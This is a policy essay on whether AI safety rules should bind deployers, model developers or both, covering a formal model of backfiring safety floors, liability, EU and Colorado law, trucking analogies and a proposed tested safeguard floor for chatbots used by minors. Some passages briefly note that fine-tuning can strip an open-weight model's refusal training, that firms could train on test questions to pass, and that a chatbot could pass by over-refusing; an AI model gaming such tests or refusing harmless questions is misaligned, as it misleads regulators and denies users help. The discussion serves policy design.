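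From January 1, 2027, California's AB 1609 requires a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let online customers ask for a person during working hours. The business must try in good faith to connect them within 15 minutes or, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, arrange an appointment within one business day. It must also tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $5,000 per violation, while GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) puts it at $10,000.

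The revenue threshold exempts nearly all the small, low-margin deployers, but some may get the human-transfer feature anyway. PYMNTS reports that the customer-service software companies Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building it into their AI products. Zendesk has also stopped charging for conversations that a human finishes, which makes each transfer a little cheaper. A small shop that uses such software could therefore have the feature without paying to develop it, but would still have to pay someone to answer customers.

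## Regulating the deployer, the model developer or both

Zendesk and other software companies are building transfers to human staff into products that many small shops use, so a duty on a few suppliers could sometimes achieve more than the same duty on every shop. Lawmakers could similarly regulate AI deployers, the model developers they buy from, or both. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) showed that a weak rule on deployers alone can make a product less safe than it would be with no rule, because the developer responds by doing less. This is a risk of starting with deployers, although their knowledge of what their products are for seems a good reason to do so.

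### How a safety floor can backfire

Their formal model has a regulator, a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist deployer that adapts the AI for one market. In the simplest version, a single number measures how safe the product is. The players move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the deployer (*θ*), for the developer, or for both.
2. The two firms agree on how to share the revenue. The developer gets a fraction *δ* and the deployer gets the rest.
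3. The developer builds the model and raises its safety from zero to *β*₀.
4. The deployer adapts the model and raises its safety further, to *β*₁.
5. The firms sell the product for *r*·*β*₁ and share the money.

Each firm cares only about its own profit:

developer's profit = *δ*·*r*·*β*₁ − *c*₀·*β*₀²

deployer's profit = (1 − *δ*)·*r*·*β*₁ − *c*₁·(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

In the model, revenue rises with safety, as if customers could see how safe the product was and paid more for a safer one. The model does not include harm to outsiders. Costs rise with the square of effort, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Either firm can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing.

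With no rule, the developer contributes *δ*·*r*/(2*c*₀) to the product's safety, and the deployer adds (1 − *δ*)·*r*/(2*c*₁) regardless of how much the developer contributes. If the firms split the revenue equally and *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1, each firm contributes 0.25 and the product's safety is 0.5. The table applies the model's formulas to several possible rules.

| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
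| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Deployer must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor of 0.4 makes the product less safe, even though the product was already safer than that. The floor lets the developer do nothing and still count on a product with a safety of 0.4. The developer loses some revenue but saves the whole cost of its own work, so it comes out slightly ahead. The deployer raises its contribution from 0.25 to 0.4, which doesn't fully replace what the developer withdrew. The deployer complies because it still earns a profit of 0.04 and would otherwise earn nothing.

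In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. With a floor below 0.375, the developer carries on as before because it would lose too much revenue by doing nothing. A floor of 0.5 or more cannot backfire, because the law guarantees at least the safety that the firms would have chosen without it. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some floor just below the voluntary level backfires whenever both firms get a share of the revenue. The range of floors that backfire is wider when the developer's share is larger.

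A strict floor on the deployer raises safety, but at the deployer's expense. The deployer will stay in business as long as the gap it must fill, *θ* − *β*₀, is no more than √((1 − *δ*)·*r*·*θ*/*c*₁). The developer does just enough safety work to keep the gap at that limit, which leaves the deployer with no profit. A deployer whose margins were already thin would then have nothing to absorb a rise in its costs.

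Minimum safety requirements for both firms, set at suitable levels, leave both better off than no rule. The firms could agree to do the extra safety work without a law, but the deployer moves last and would save money by breaking its promise. The developer knows this, so it does less safety work too. A legal minimum makes the deployer's promise believable, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

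Regulating both firms can still reduce safety if the developer's floor is too low. With floors of 0.1 for the developer and 0.45 for the deployer, safety would fall to 0.45. To rule out backfiring in this example, the developer's floor has to be at least 0.25, which the developer would contribute anyway. A floor on the developer alone cannot backfire here, but the developer would abandon the product if it had to reach more than about 0.68, so the highest safety this rule could achieve is about 0.93.

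A regulator would rarely know the voluntary level of safety, which also differs between products. In an example with three deployers in different markets, Laufer and colleagues found that a single safety floor for all three lowered safety in two of the markets. Adding a floor for the developer removed the problem.

The size of the effect depends on how the firms share revenue. The table uses a fixed, even split, but in the full model the firms negotiate the split after they learn the rule. If they choose the split that maximises their combined profit, the floor of 0.4 does no harm, because the developer gets about 40% of the revenue and no longer gains by doing nothing. In Laufer and colleagues' own worked example, a floor of 0.49 raises the developer's share to about 88%, cuts the deployer's profit to zero, and lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49. A floor can therefore still reduce safety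 when the firms negotiate, but the reduction may be small.

### Where the assumptions matter

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies with chatbots, and finds no backfiring. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' cost formula and to the fact that they do not directly model competition between deployers or bargaining over fees.

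The formulas suggest a more specific reason. Tsoy's deployers pay for accidents, and each extra unit of safety training costs them the same, so they aim for a certain level of safety and make up whatever the developer leaves undone. A floor therefore raises safety only if it is above that level. Laufer and colleagues' deployer instead adds a fixed amount of safety to whatever the developer provides, so without a rule, any cut by the developer reduces the product's safety by the same amount.

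Neither paper has data showing which description is right. A toymaker that tests its bear until the bear passes behaves like Tsoy's deployers. One that spends a fixed $5,000 on testing, whatever the results, behaves more like the deployer in the backfiring model, and a small firm short of cash may well do that.

Competition between developers would make backfiring less likely. When the developer in the example withdraws its effort, the deployer's profit falls from 0.188 to 0.04, so the deployer would want to switch to a rival that still contributed 0.25. The developer can withdraw without losing the deployer only if switching is expensive or its rivals withdraw too. In Tsoy's extension to several developers, competition lowers their fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. A developer with many customers also has to consider those the rule does not cover. If one state set a standard for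 toys, for example, OpenAI would have little reason to weaken a model's safety training for all its customers.

Open-weight models violate more of the assumptions. The backfiring proof requires both firms to get a share of the deployer's revenue, but a developer that gives its model away usually gets none. The developer also cannot withdraw safety work from a model that people have already downloaded, although it could do less on the next one. More importantly, the theoretical model assumes that a deployer can add safety but never remove it. A firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model can undo its training to refuse harmful requests, so a minimum safety standard for the developer guarantees little about the final product.

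Regulation can also affect whether developers release their models openly. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties but does not clearly define which models qualify. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) shows that which models the regulator exempts can significantly change a developer's decision.

Even with a single developer and a closed model, one firm's safety work may not substitute for the other's. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The model developer cannot anticipate every clinical use, and the software company cannot easily find flaws inherited from the model. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Supply Chains* that a base model's design affects the products that firms fine-tune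 from it. If the deployer cannot replace the developer's work, a developer that skips it risks leaving the deployer unable to sell the product legally. A rule on deployers alone is then less likely to backfire, but it may require something they cannot do.

The backfiring model also assumes that everyone can see exactly how safe the product is. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) reports that no single firm in the chain has a complete picture of how the system works, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that firms often see little beyond the companies they have contracts with. Customers see even less, so safety may earn the firms nothing. If so, firms make little voluntary effort that a safety floor could displace. Backfiring is therefore a smaller danger for talking toys, where parents cannot judge the safeguards, than for products whose business clients demand proof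 of safety.

Perfect compliance is another doubtful assumption. LexisNexis' *How the EU's rules on AI models will ripple down the value chain* considers it unlikely that the EU's AI Office could monitor the potentially huge number of firms that fine-tune models. In the example with a floor of 0.4, the developer cuts its effort only if it thinks the deployer is more than 80% likely to comply, so a rule that developers expect deployers to ignore will not backfire. But if the developer counts on compliance and the deployer ignores the rule, safety falls to 0.25, half its level without the rule.

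Laufer says the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. It shows a risk that regulators should check for. That risk is greatest when one developer dominates, deployers can replace that developer's safety work, and the legal safety minimum is just below what the firms already do.

### Arguments for each target

The main argument for regulating deployers is that they can often prevent harm at the lowest cost. The Cato Institute makes this argument about securities firms that use a general-purpose model. A broker has a compliance team and knows securities law, while the model's developer may not know that a broker is using its product. The same reasoning applies to a pharmacy that can check its chatbot's answers about doses, but it applies less well to a two-person startup with no compliance team.

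For some other harms, the developer is better placed to provide the safeguard. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data. A developer can do this once, and more reliably than deployers could by each building overlapping safeguards. The saving could be large in a market with many deployers. In Tsoy's model, each deployer's safety target falls as the number of deployers rises, while the developer's investment becomes more valuable because every deployer benefits from it. With enough customers, the developer may invest so much in safety that deployers invest nothing. But it may still invest too little, because its fees do not capture all the value that deployers get from its investment.

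Williams and colleagues apply these considerations to firms that modify a model, whether by fine-tuning it or by building tools around it. They set out three options:

- Regulators could bind these firms directly, for example by making them test a modified model for dangerous new abilities or report incidents.
- Regulators could make the original developer reduce the risks from modification, for example by adding safeguards or restricting what customers may change.
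- Governments could add no new rules, but clarify how injury law applies and publish voluntary guidance.

They are cautious about regulating these firms directly because there are so many, ranging from individuals to large corporations, and one set of duties would not suit them all. Compliance costs could also fall hardest on the smallest firms. However, the original developer cannot foresee every modification, and it may forbid useful ones if it fears liability. If its safeguards fail, a regulator with no power over the firm that modified the model cannot step in.

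Williams and colleagues therefore recommend guidance for everyone and developer duties that cover the risks from modification. They would add direct rules only for firms that could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This is more cautious than regulating both developers and deployers, but the two positions are compatible because a duty on the developer does most to prevent backfiring.

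Their proposals leave out many of the deployers that matter here. They cover only the EU and the UK, and they exclude firms that use a model without modifying it. A toymaker that puts an unmodified model into a teddy bear for three-year-olds would fall outside them, although its choice of customer creates much of the risk.

### Sharing the liability

Courts could also divide responsibility between deployer and developer after somebody is hurt. In theory, how they divide it may not matter. Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the deployers' existing liability to the developer, the developer charges higher fees and nobody's safety investment changes. This result holds only if deployers can pay for the harm they cause, and many small ones can't.

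*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) cites Hay and Spier's earlier finding that, for ordinary products, making only the user liable works well if users have enough money to pay damages and can see how much the manufacturer spent on safety. If users cannot pay in full, making the manufacturer pay the rest may help.

De Chiara and colleagues then model a developer whose spending on accuracy is hidden and an operator, such as a doctor or an engineer, who relies on the AI's advice. If the operator is liable, they have good reason to check the advice, but the developer has no reason to spend money on accuracy because nobody can see the spending. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the operator has less reason to check. Operator liability is better only when it leads to checking that matters, so the case for developer liability grows as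 models become more accurate. The researchers also find an effect similar to backfiring, in which operators get better at catching errors and the developer may respond by making the AI less accurate.

These results favour making every firm that can reduce the harm pay for some of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from Shavell's work, reasoning that any party with nothing to lose will do too little to prevent harm. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) adds that insurance should not relieve an AI provider of all responsibility, since a fully insured provider would cut its spending on safety.

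The shares need not be equal or fixed. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes that when someone removes a model's guardrails, liability should shift from the developer to the deployer or user. That would be fair to the developer, but the victim may collect nothing if the deployer has no money. Joint and several liability addresses that problem by letting a victim collect the whole award from any one of the parties at fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) recommends it for negligent deployers and users of generative AI. The study's experiments with mock jurors suggest that jurors are unlikely to blame an innocent company just because it can pay, which is one objection to the rule. If the rule also covered negligent developers, a developer that kept supplying a dangerous toymaker could have to pay what the toymaker couldn't. The developer would then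 have a reason to check its customers, much as freight brokers now have a reason to check carriers.

Liability does not remove every reason to underinvest in safety. A deployer that tests its product also produces tools and knowledge that other deployers can use, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), so each has an incentive to let others do the testing. Price competition can make underinvestment worse. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2026) model two deployers that fine-tune the same developer's model. They find that lower prices can reduce what deployers earn from improving quality, which weakens their incentive to invest in it. In their model, policies that make deployers compete on quality, such as stopping false claims about a product, always benefit consumers. The model covers quality in general, so the result applies to safety only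 where customers can recognise a safer product.

### What trucking can test

The stability-control rule bound a few truck manufacturers, while the logging-device rule bound nearly every carrier and led to much more cheating. The rules also controlled different things, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference in cheating came from whom each rule bound, or whether regulators should bind the few suppliers and leave their many customers alone. A carrier benefits from a truck that stays upright, whereas an accurate log can cost it money. If the law had made manufacturers build logging devices into their trucks, some carriers would still have wanted to falsify their hours, and drivers would still have had a reason to hurry.

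The logging rule also relied on the suppliers of logging devices, some of which helped carriers cheat. The largest model developers are more like truck manufacturers, which have a lot to lose, but a little-known company that rents out a modified open-weight model may be more like the suppliers of fraudulent logging devices.

Neither rule shows whether a weak minimum standard backfires. Manufacturers could not have cut their own work on driving hours in response to the logging rule, because they were not doing any. A test would need a rule that made carriers reach a level of safety that manufacturers were already helping to provide.

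The proposed rule on automatic emergency braking places duties on both manufacturers and carriers because a manufacturer cannot stop a carrier from neglecting the brakes after the sale, not because of any concern about backfiring. A model developer has more control, since it can keep running its own filters for as long as the deployer rents the model, but it cannot make the deployer leave optional safeguards on.

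## Designing a minimum safeguard requirement

Model developers often cannot make deployers keep a safeguard switched on, but a law can. Few of the rules that bind deployers in December 2026 require this. Most require notices, records or human oversight. The EU has postponed its main deployer duties until at least late 2027.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The table draws on the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July; the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*; the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026); and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026).

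| Rule | Whom it binds | Start | Who checks | Small firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU duty to disclose AI | Firms that offer a chatbot under their own name | August 2, 2026 | Mainly national authorities | Covered, with lower maximum fines |
| EU ban on AI-made child abuse material and intimate images without consent | Firms that offer or use such systems | December 2, 2026 | Mainly national authorities | Covered, with lower maximum fines |
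| EU deployer duties | Organisations that use "high-risk" AI | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | Mainly national authorities | Covered, with lower maximum fines |
| Colorado's AI law | Firms that use AI in major decisions about people, and their suppliers | January 1, 2027 | State attorney general | Covered |
| Google's terms | Customers who build on its Gemini models | March 23, 2026 | Google | Same terms as large firms |

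In EU law, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, not any firm that builds on another company's model. A firm that has an AI system developed and offers it under its own name is a "provider". A toymaker that puts OpenAI's model in a bear is therefore a provider, while an employer that uses bought software to rank job applicants is a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of deployers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring and some safety components of regulated products. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. These duties were due to start in August 2026,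 but the EU delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Small firms have the same duties as large ones under Article 26. The Act's concessions mostly help small providers, which may use a simplified documentation form and scale their quality controls to their size. Maximum fines are also lower for small and medium-sized firms. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, their maximum is the lower of a fixed sum and a share of turnover. For failing to disclose that a chatbot is AI, those limits are €15 million and 3%, so a firm with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €30,000.

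An ordinary companion app would usually fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Act requires the app to tell users that they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious, but does not require it to have a crisis procedure or pass a safety test.

The ban that began on December 2 comes closest to a minimum safeguard requirement. It covers any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the forbidden images and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Union gives examples, including refusal training, filters and abuse detection, but leaves the choice to the provider. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Organisations that merely use a system break the ban only if they use it to make such images.

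A firm can also take on a provider's heavier duties by changing a system. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives three ways this happens: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. A small firm that turned a general chatbot into a tool for ranking job applicants would become the tool's provider. The original provider would have to share documentation, known faults and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in a contract could therefore leave the small firm without this help. (A separate clause requires suppliers of models and components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on what help they will give, which may narrow the gap.)

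There is a separate threshold for modifying general-purpose models. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), anyone who modifies a model can become its provider by using a third as much computing power as the original training did. Few small firms would come near that. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the EU was still writing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification to a high-risk system.

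Colorado's first AI law never took effect. The governor signed it in May 2024, its start date moved from February to June 2026, and a narrower law replaced it in May 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that a pending lawsuit by xAI could delay the replacement too.

The new law applies when an AI system's output affects a decision about someone's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential public services. The deployer must give notice beforehand. If the decision goes against the person, the deployer has 30 days to explain it and the AI's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". That phrase might let a low-margin firm argue that it cannot afford a reviewer. Developers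 must tell deployers about a system's limitations and known harmful uses, and both developers and deployers must keep records for three years.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and a firm usually gets 60 days to fix a violation unless it broke them knowingly or repeatedly. The Colorado General Assembly set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs two-fifths of a full-time post, which will not be enough to check many deployers.

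According to the National Law Review, the new law drops the old one's exemption for small businesses and its protection for firms that followed recognised risk frameworks. The privacy group EPIC objects that many likely users of the technology are still exempt. Most general chatbots are outside the law if nobody markets them or sets them up for such decisions and their terms of use prohibit using them that way.

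Google's contract is stricter about children than any of these laws. It forbids customers to use Gemini in a service directed at, or likely to be used by, people under 18, which would rule out many homework tutors. But Google does little to check new customers, and PIRG found toymakers advertising its models anyway. OpenAI allows children's products. A developer can cut off a customer without going to court, and losing access may hurt a small firm more than a fine, but the developer would also lose that customer's revenue.

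### Suppliers or users

A regulator can supervise a few model developers far more easily than thousands of deployers. Evidence from trucking gives this some support. The stability-control rule, which bound a few manufacturers, led to much less cheating than the logging-device rule, though carriers also had less reason to cheat on stability control.

Rules for developers alone would not be enough, because a developer may not know that its model is inside a teddy bear, and it cannot test a product it has never seen. Such rules would also miss a deployer that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model. Developers should supply the safeguards that nearly every product needs, and deployers should handle whatever depends on the product, such as the age of its users. Binding both also lowers the risk that the requirement backfires. Neither should be able to escape its duties by contract, as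 the EU and Colorado rules partly allow.

### A required feature or a tested result

The stability-control rule required a driving test for rollover control but only defined the equipment for skid control, so systems with weak skid control could comply. The 1975 braking standard had the opposite problem, because it required performance that the available equipment could not reliably deliver.

For chatbots, a test that includes long conversations is more informative than a required feature such as a published crisis procedure. But a company can train its model on the test questions until it passes, without making the model safer in general, so the regulator would have to keep some test conversations secret and replace them often. The regulator should require features only for things that a test conversation cannot measure, such as whether a parent who complains gets an answer.

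### Switching safeguards off

Deletion credits lowered the price of a truck for buyers who went without emergency braking. An AI developer would create a similar incentive by charging less for unfiltered access to its model. Banning the removal of safeguards would not be enough by itself, since users may tamper with them, as some drivers did with speed limiters.

Some deployers have good reasons to remove a filter. A sexual-health service for teenagers needs to discuss subjects that a general children's filter might block. A total ban on removal would make such a service worse or push it to an open-weight model with no filter. A better rule would let a deployer replace a default safeguard with its own if the finished product still passes the test. The developer should charge the same price with the filter on or off, so that nobody removes it to save money.

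### Self-certification or outside checks

Self-certification worked badly for truck logging devices. Many sellers of children's chatbots have as little to lose as the suppliers of those devices did, so their self-certification alone would be weak evidence that they meet the requirement.

Requiring an outside assessor for every product would be slow and expensive, and the assessor would depend on fees from the firms it judged. The EU's delay shows how long such a system can take to set up. A cheaper method is to have firms run a standard test themselves and publish the results, while the regulator buys some products anonymously and retests them. PIRG has done much the same with toys on a charity's budget.

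Spot checks need a penalty large enough to deter small firms. Suppose the regulator retests one product in 20 each year, and a firm saves $10,000 by faking its test. A fine would have to exceed $200,000 to deter the firm. That is far above the EU's €30,000 limit for a firm with a €1 million turnover, and more than many startups could pay. Removing the product from app stores until it passes would be a stronger deterrent, although some sellers would return under new names.

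### Exemptions for small firms

Small carriers would have benefited most from an exemption from the hours rules, but they also broke those rules most often. An exemption for small AI firms could similarly excuse the firms with the weakest safeguards. Staff numbers and revenue are also poor measures of danger, because a five-person company can run a chatbot that a million children use.

The proposed rule on emergency braking would give small manufacturers an extra year to comply instead of an exemption. For AI, the extra time should run from a fixed calendar date. If it ran from a company's founding, a seller could get more time by opening a new company.

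Extra time to comply does not remove fixed costs, which can drive honest small firms out of the market. Large carriers often supported mandates that would cost them little but cost their smaller rivals more, and large AI firms may do the same. A regulator can reduce this advantage without lowering the standard by providing the test and the reporting forms for free.

### Compulsory insurance

A deployer with no assets cannot compensate anyone it harms, which is a reason to make insurance compulsory. Trucking's $750,000 minimum has not changed since 1985, and truck insurers have rarely given small carriers credit for safety equipment, so raising the minimum would do little to make those carriers safer. To avoid repeating these faults, an AI minimum should rise automatically with inflation, and insurers should use test results to set premiums.

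An insurance requirement may still be the wrong first step, because insurers have few past claims to go on and can now exclude generative AI from standard policies. If hardly any insurer will sell the required policy, the requirement would effectively ban small firms.

Lawmakers could instead make developers and online marketplaces share liability when they keep supplying or selling a product they know to be dangerous. These companies might then turn away safe small deployers too, since some brokers now reject safe small carriers along with unsafe ones in response to their new liability.

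Colorado took a more limited step for discrimination claims. Courts there must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and a contract generally cannot make one pay for the other's discrimination. This protects a small deployer from a powerful supplier's contract terms. But the law does not add joint and several liability, so a victim may be unable to collect a bankrupt deployer's share.

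### Measuring harm as well as compliance

A regulator that counted only violations of driving-hours limits would have called the logging-device mandate a success, even though small carriers' crashes did not fall. Colorado's attorney general will have to report each year on cases and cure periods, neither of which shows whether AI decisions became fairer.

A chatbot regulator should test a random sample of products before and after the rule takes effect. It could also choose half the deployers at random to comply six months early, which would provide the comparison group that studies of trucking rules have lacked. Some children would get the protection later than others, as happens in any phase-in.

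Incident reports are harder to use. A firm that looks carefully for harmful conversations will report more of them than one that never looks, and the total may rise as products improve. The regulator should therefore not rank firms by how many incidents they report.

### A floor for chatbots open to minors

Consumer chatbots that minors use are a good candidate for a minimum safeguard requirement, because the users cannot judge the safeguards and the worst harms are severe. The thresholds and costs below are illustrative.

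The floor would cover any consumer chatbot that people under 18 are likely to use. Deployers would have to treat every user as a minor until they had checked that the user was an adult, whereas SB 243 gives operators a reason not to ask users' ages. Adults who want an unrestricted chatbot would have to prove their age and give up some privacy. In California and New York, the floor could also apply to toys when the temporary bans end.

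The model developer would have to

- provide a setting for minors that is on by default and costs nothing extra;
- make that setting block sexual conversation, encouragement of self-harm and practical help with weapons or drugs, and refer users in crisis to a helpline;
- check the whole conversation, since Kumma's worst answers came late in long ones;
- ask each new customer what the product is and whether minors will use it;
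- warn customers before it changes the model.

The deployer would have to leave the setting on or replace it with safeguards that pass the same test. A firm that ran an open-weight model would have to supply its own safeguards. Every deployer would also have to answer complaints, name a person who can switch the product off, and test the finished product before release and after every change of model. It would not be allowed to design the chatbot to discourage users from leaving.

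In the test, a second AI model would play a child in 3,000 conversations, half of them long, and raise dangerous subjects both directly and gradually. The chatbot would fail if it gave a single seriously harmful answer. If it passed, the regulator could be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than about one in 1,000 such conversations. With only 300 test conversations, the limit would be one in 100. If a product had 10 million conversations a year and one in 1,000 were as risky as those in the test, a chatbot that only just met the one-in-1,000 limit would still give about ten seriously harmful answers a year.

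This standard is strict enough that some good products will fail by chance. A chatbot that fails once in 10,000 risky conversations would fail the test about 26% of the time. The firm should be able to fix the fault and retest with new conversations, but it should have to publish every attempt, so that it cannot quietly retest a bad product until it passes.

The test would use another 500 conversations to check for false alarms, as the proposed emergency braking test does with a steel plate. The chatbot would have to give useful answers to at least 95% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as puberty or a war in a history lesson. Without this check, a firm could pass by making its chatbot refuse almost everything.

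The deployer would report serious incidents to the regulator and the developer within ten days. Once a year, it would also report how many conversations, complaints and crisis referrals it had, along with all its test results. It would keep flagged conversations for six months, the EU's minimum for logs from high-risk AI systems, and then delete them because children's conversations are sensitive.

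The costs below are for the small and large tutoring firms from the earlier example, which have 10 million and 1 billion conversations a year and make a gross profit of one cent per conversation. They are based on the assumptions that staff time costs $50 an hour, that each test conversation costs $1, and that the developer recovers the cost of the filter by raising its ordinary fee.

| Yearly cost | Small deployer | Large deployer |
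| --- | --- | --- |
| Filter, 0.1 cents per conversation | $10,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Four runs of the test | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Staff time to review the results, 20 hours a run | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Complaints and flagged conversations | $10,400 | $1,040,000 |
| Annual report, 40 hours | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$40,400** | **$2,060,000** |
| Share of gross profit | 40% | 21% |

The small firm could recover its cost by raising its price from 4 cents a conversation to 4.4 cents, and it would lose fewer customers if its competitors also had to meet the minimum safeguard requirement. It would pay extra for age checks only if it wanted to offer an adult version.

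At the US Department of Transportation's value of $13.2 million per avoided death, the requirement would pay for itself if it prevented one death a year for every 327 firms of this size. Nobody knows whether it would prevent that many. Fewer injuries and less distress would add to its benefits, while the loss of useful conversations would offset some of them.

### The case against any floor

Fixed costs are a serious problem for the smallest firms. Testing and reporting would cost each tutoring company $20,000 a year, which is a fifth of the small one's gross profit but only 0.2% of the large one's. A firm a tenth of the small one's size would have a gross profit of $10,000 and could not pay. Some good products would disappear, such as a tutor in a language that large companies ignore. If the regulator ran the tests for free, the small firm's total bill would fall to $26,400. But testing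 1,000 such firms would cost the public $14 million a year, and a legislature that gives its enforcer $46,190 may not fund that.

Rules also go out of date faster than lawmakers revise them. Colorado replaced its first AI law before it took effect, and the EU changed the AI Act before its main deployer duties began. The emergency braking rule for trucks is three years late. A filter that was state of the art when a legislature wrote it into law might be useless by the time the law applied. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by setting only the aim in the statute and letting the regulator update the test each year, though this gives the regulator a lot of power and depends on it having competent staff.

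Firms may also respond to a minimum requirement by producing paperwork instead of improving safety. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the privacy association IAPP, reports that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover the AI systems concerned. Some teams treat an organisation chart as evidence of human oversight. Requiring a written policy would probably achieve little beyond the policy itself. A product test is harder to satisfy with paperwork, but firms may still stop improving their safeguards once they pass.

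The hardest objection to answer is that users and sellers may move out of the regulator's reach. A foreign seller can run an altered open-weight model on its own computers, take payment online and ignore the rule. App stores could remove the seller's app, but not its website. If approved chatbots become dull or refuse to discuss painful subjects, the teenagers most at risk may be the first to look for an unapproved one that will discuss them. The requirement could make approved products safer but leave those teenagers worse off, much as the logging mandate cut illegal hours but probably led some drivers to speed. To detect this, the regulator would have to survey teenagers regularly about which chatbots they use, including those it has never tested.
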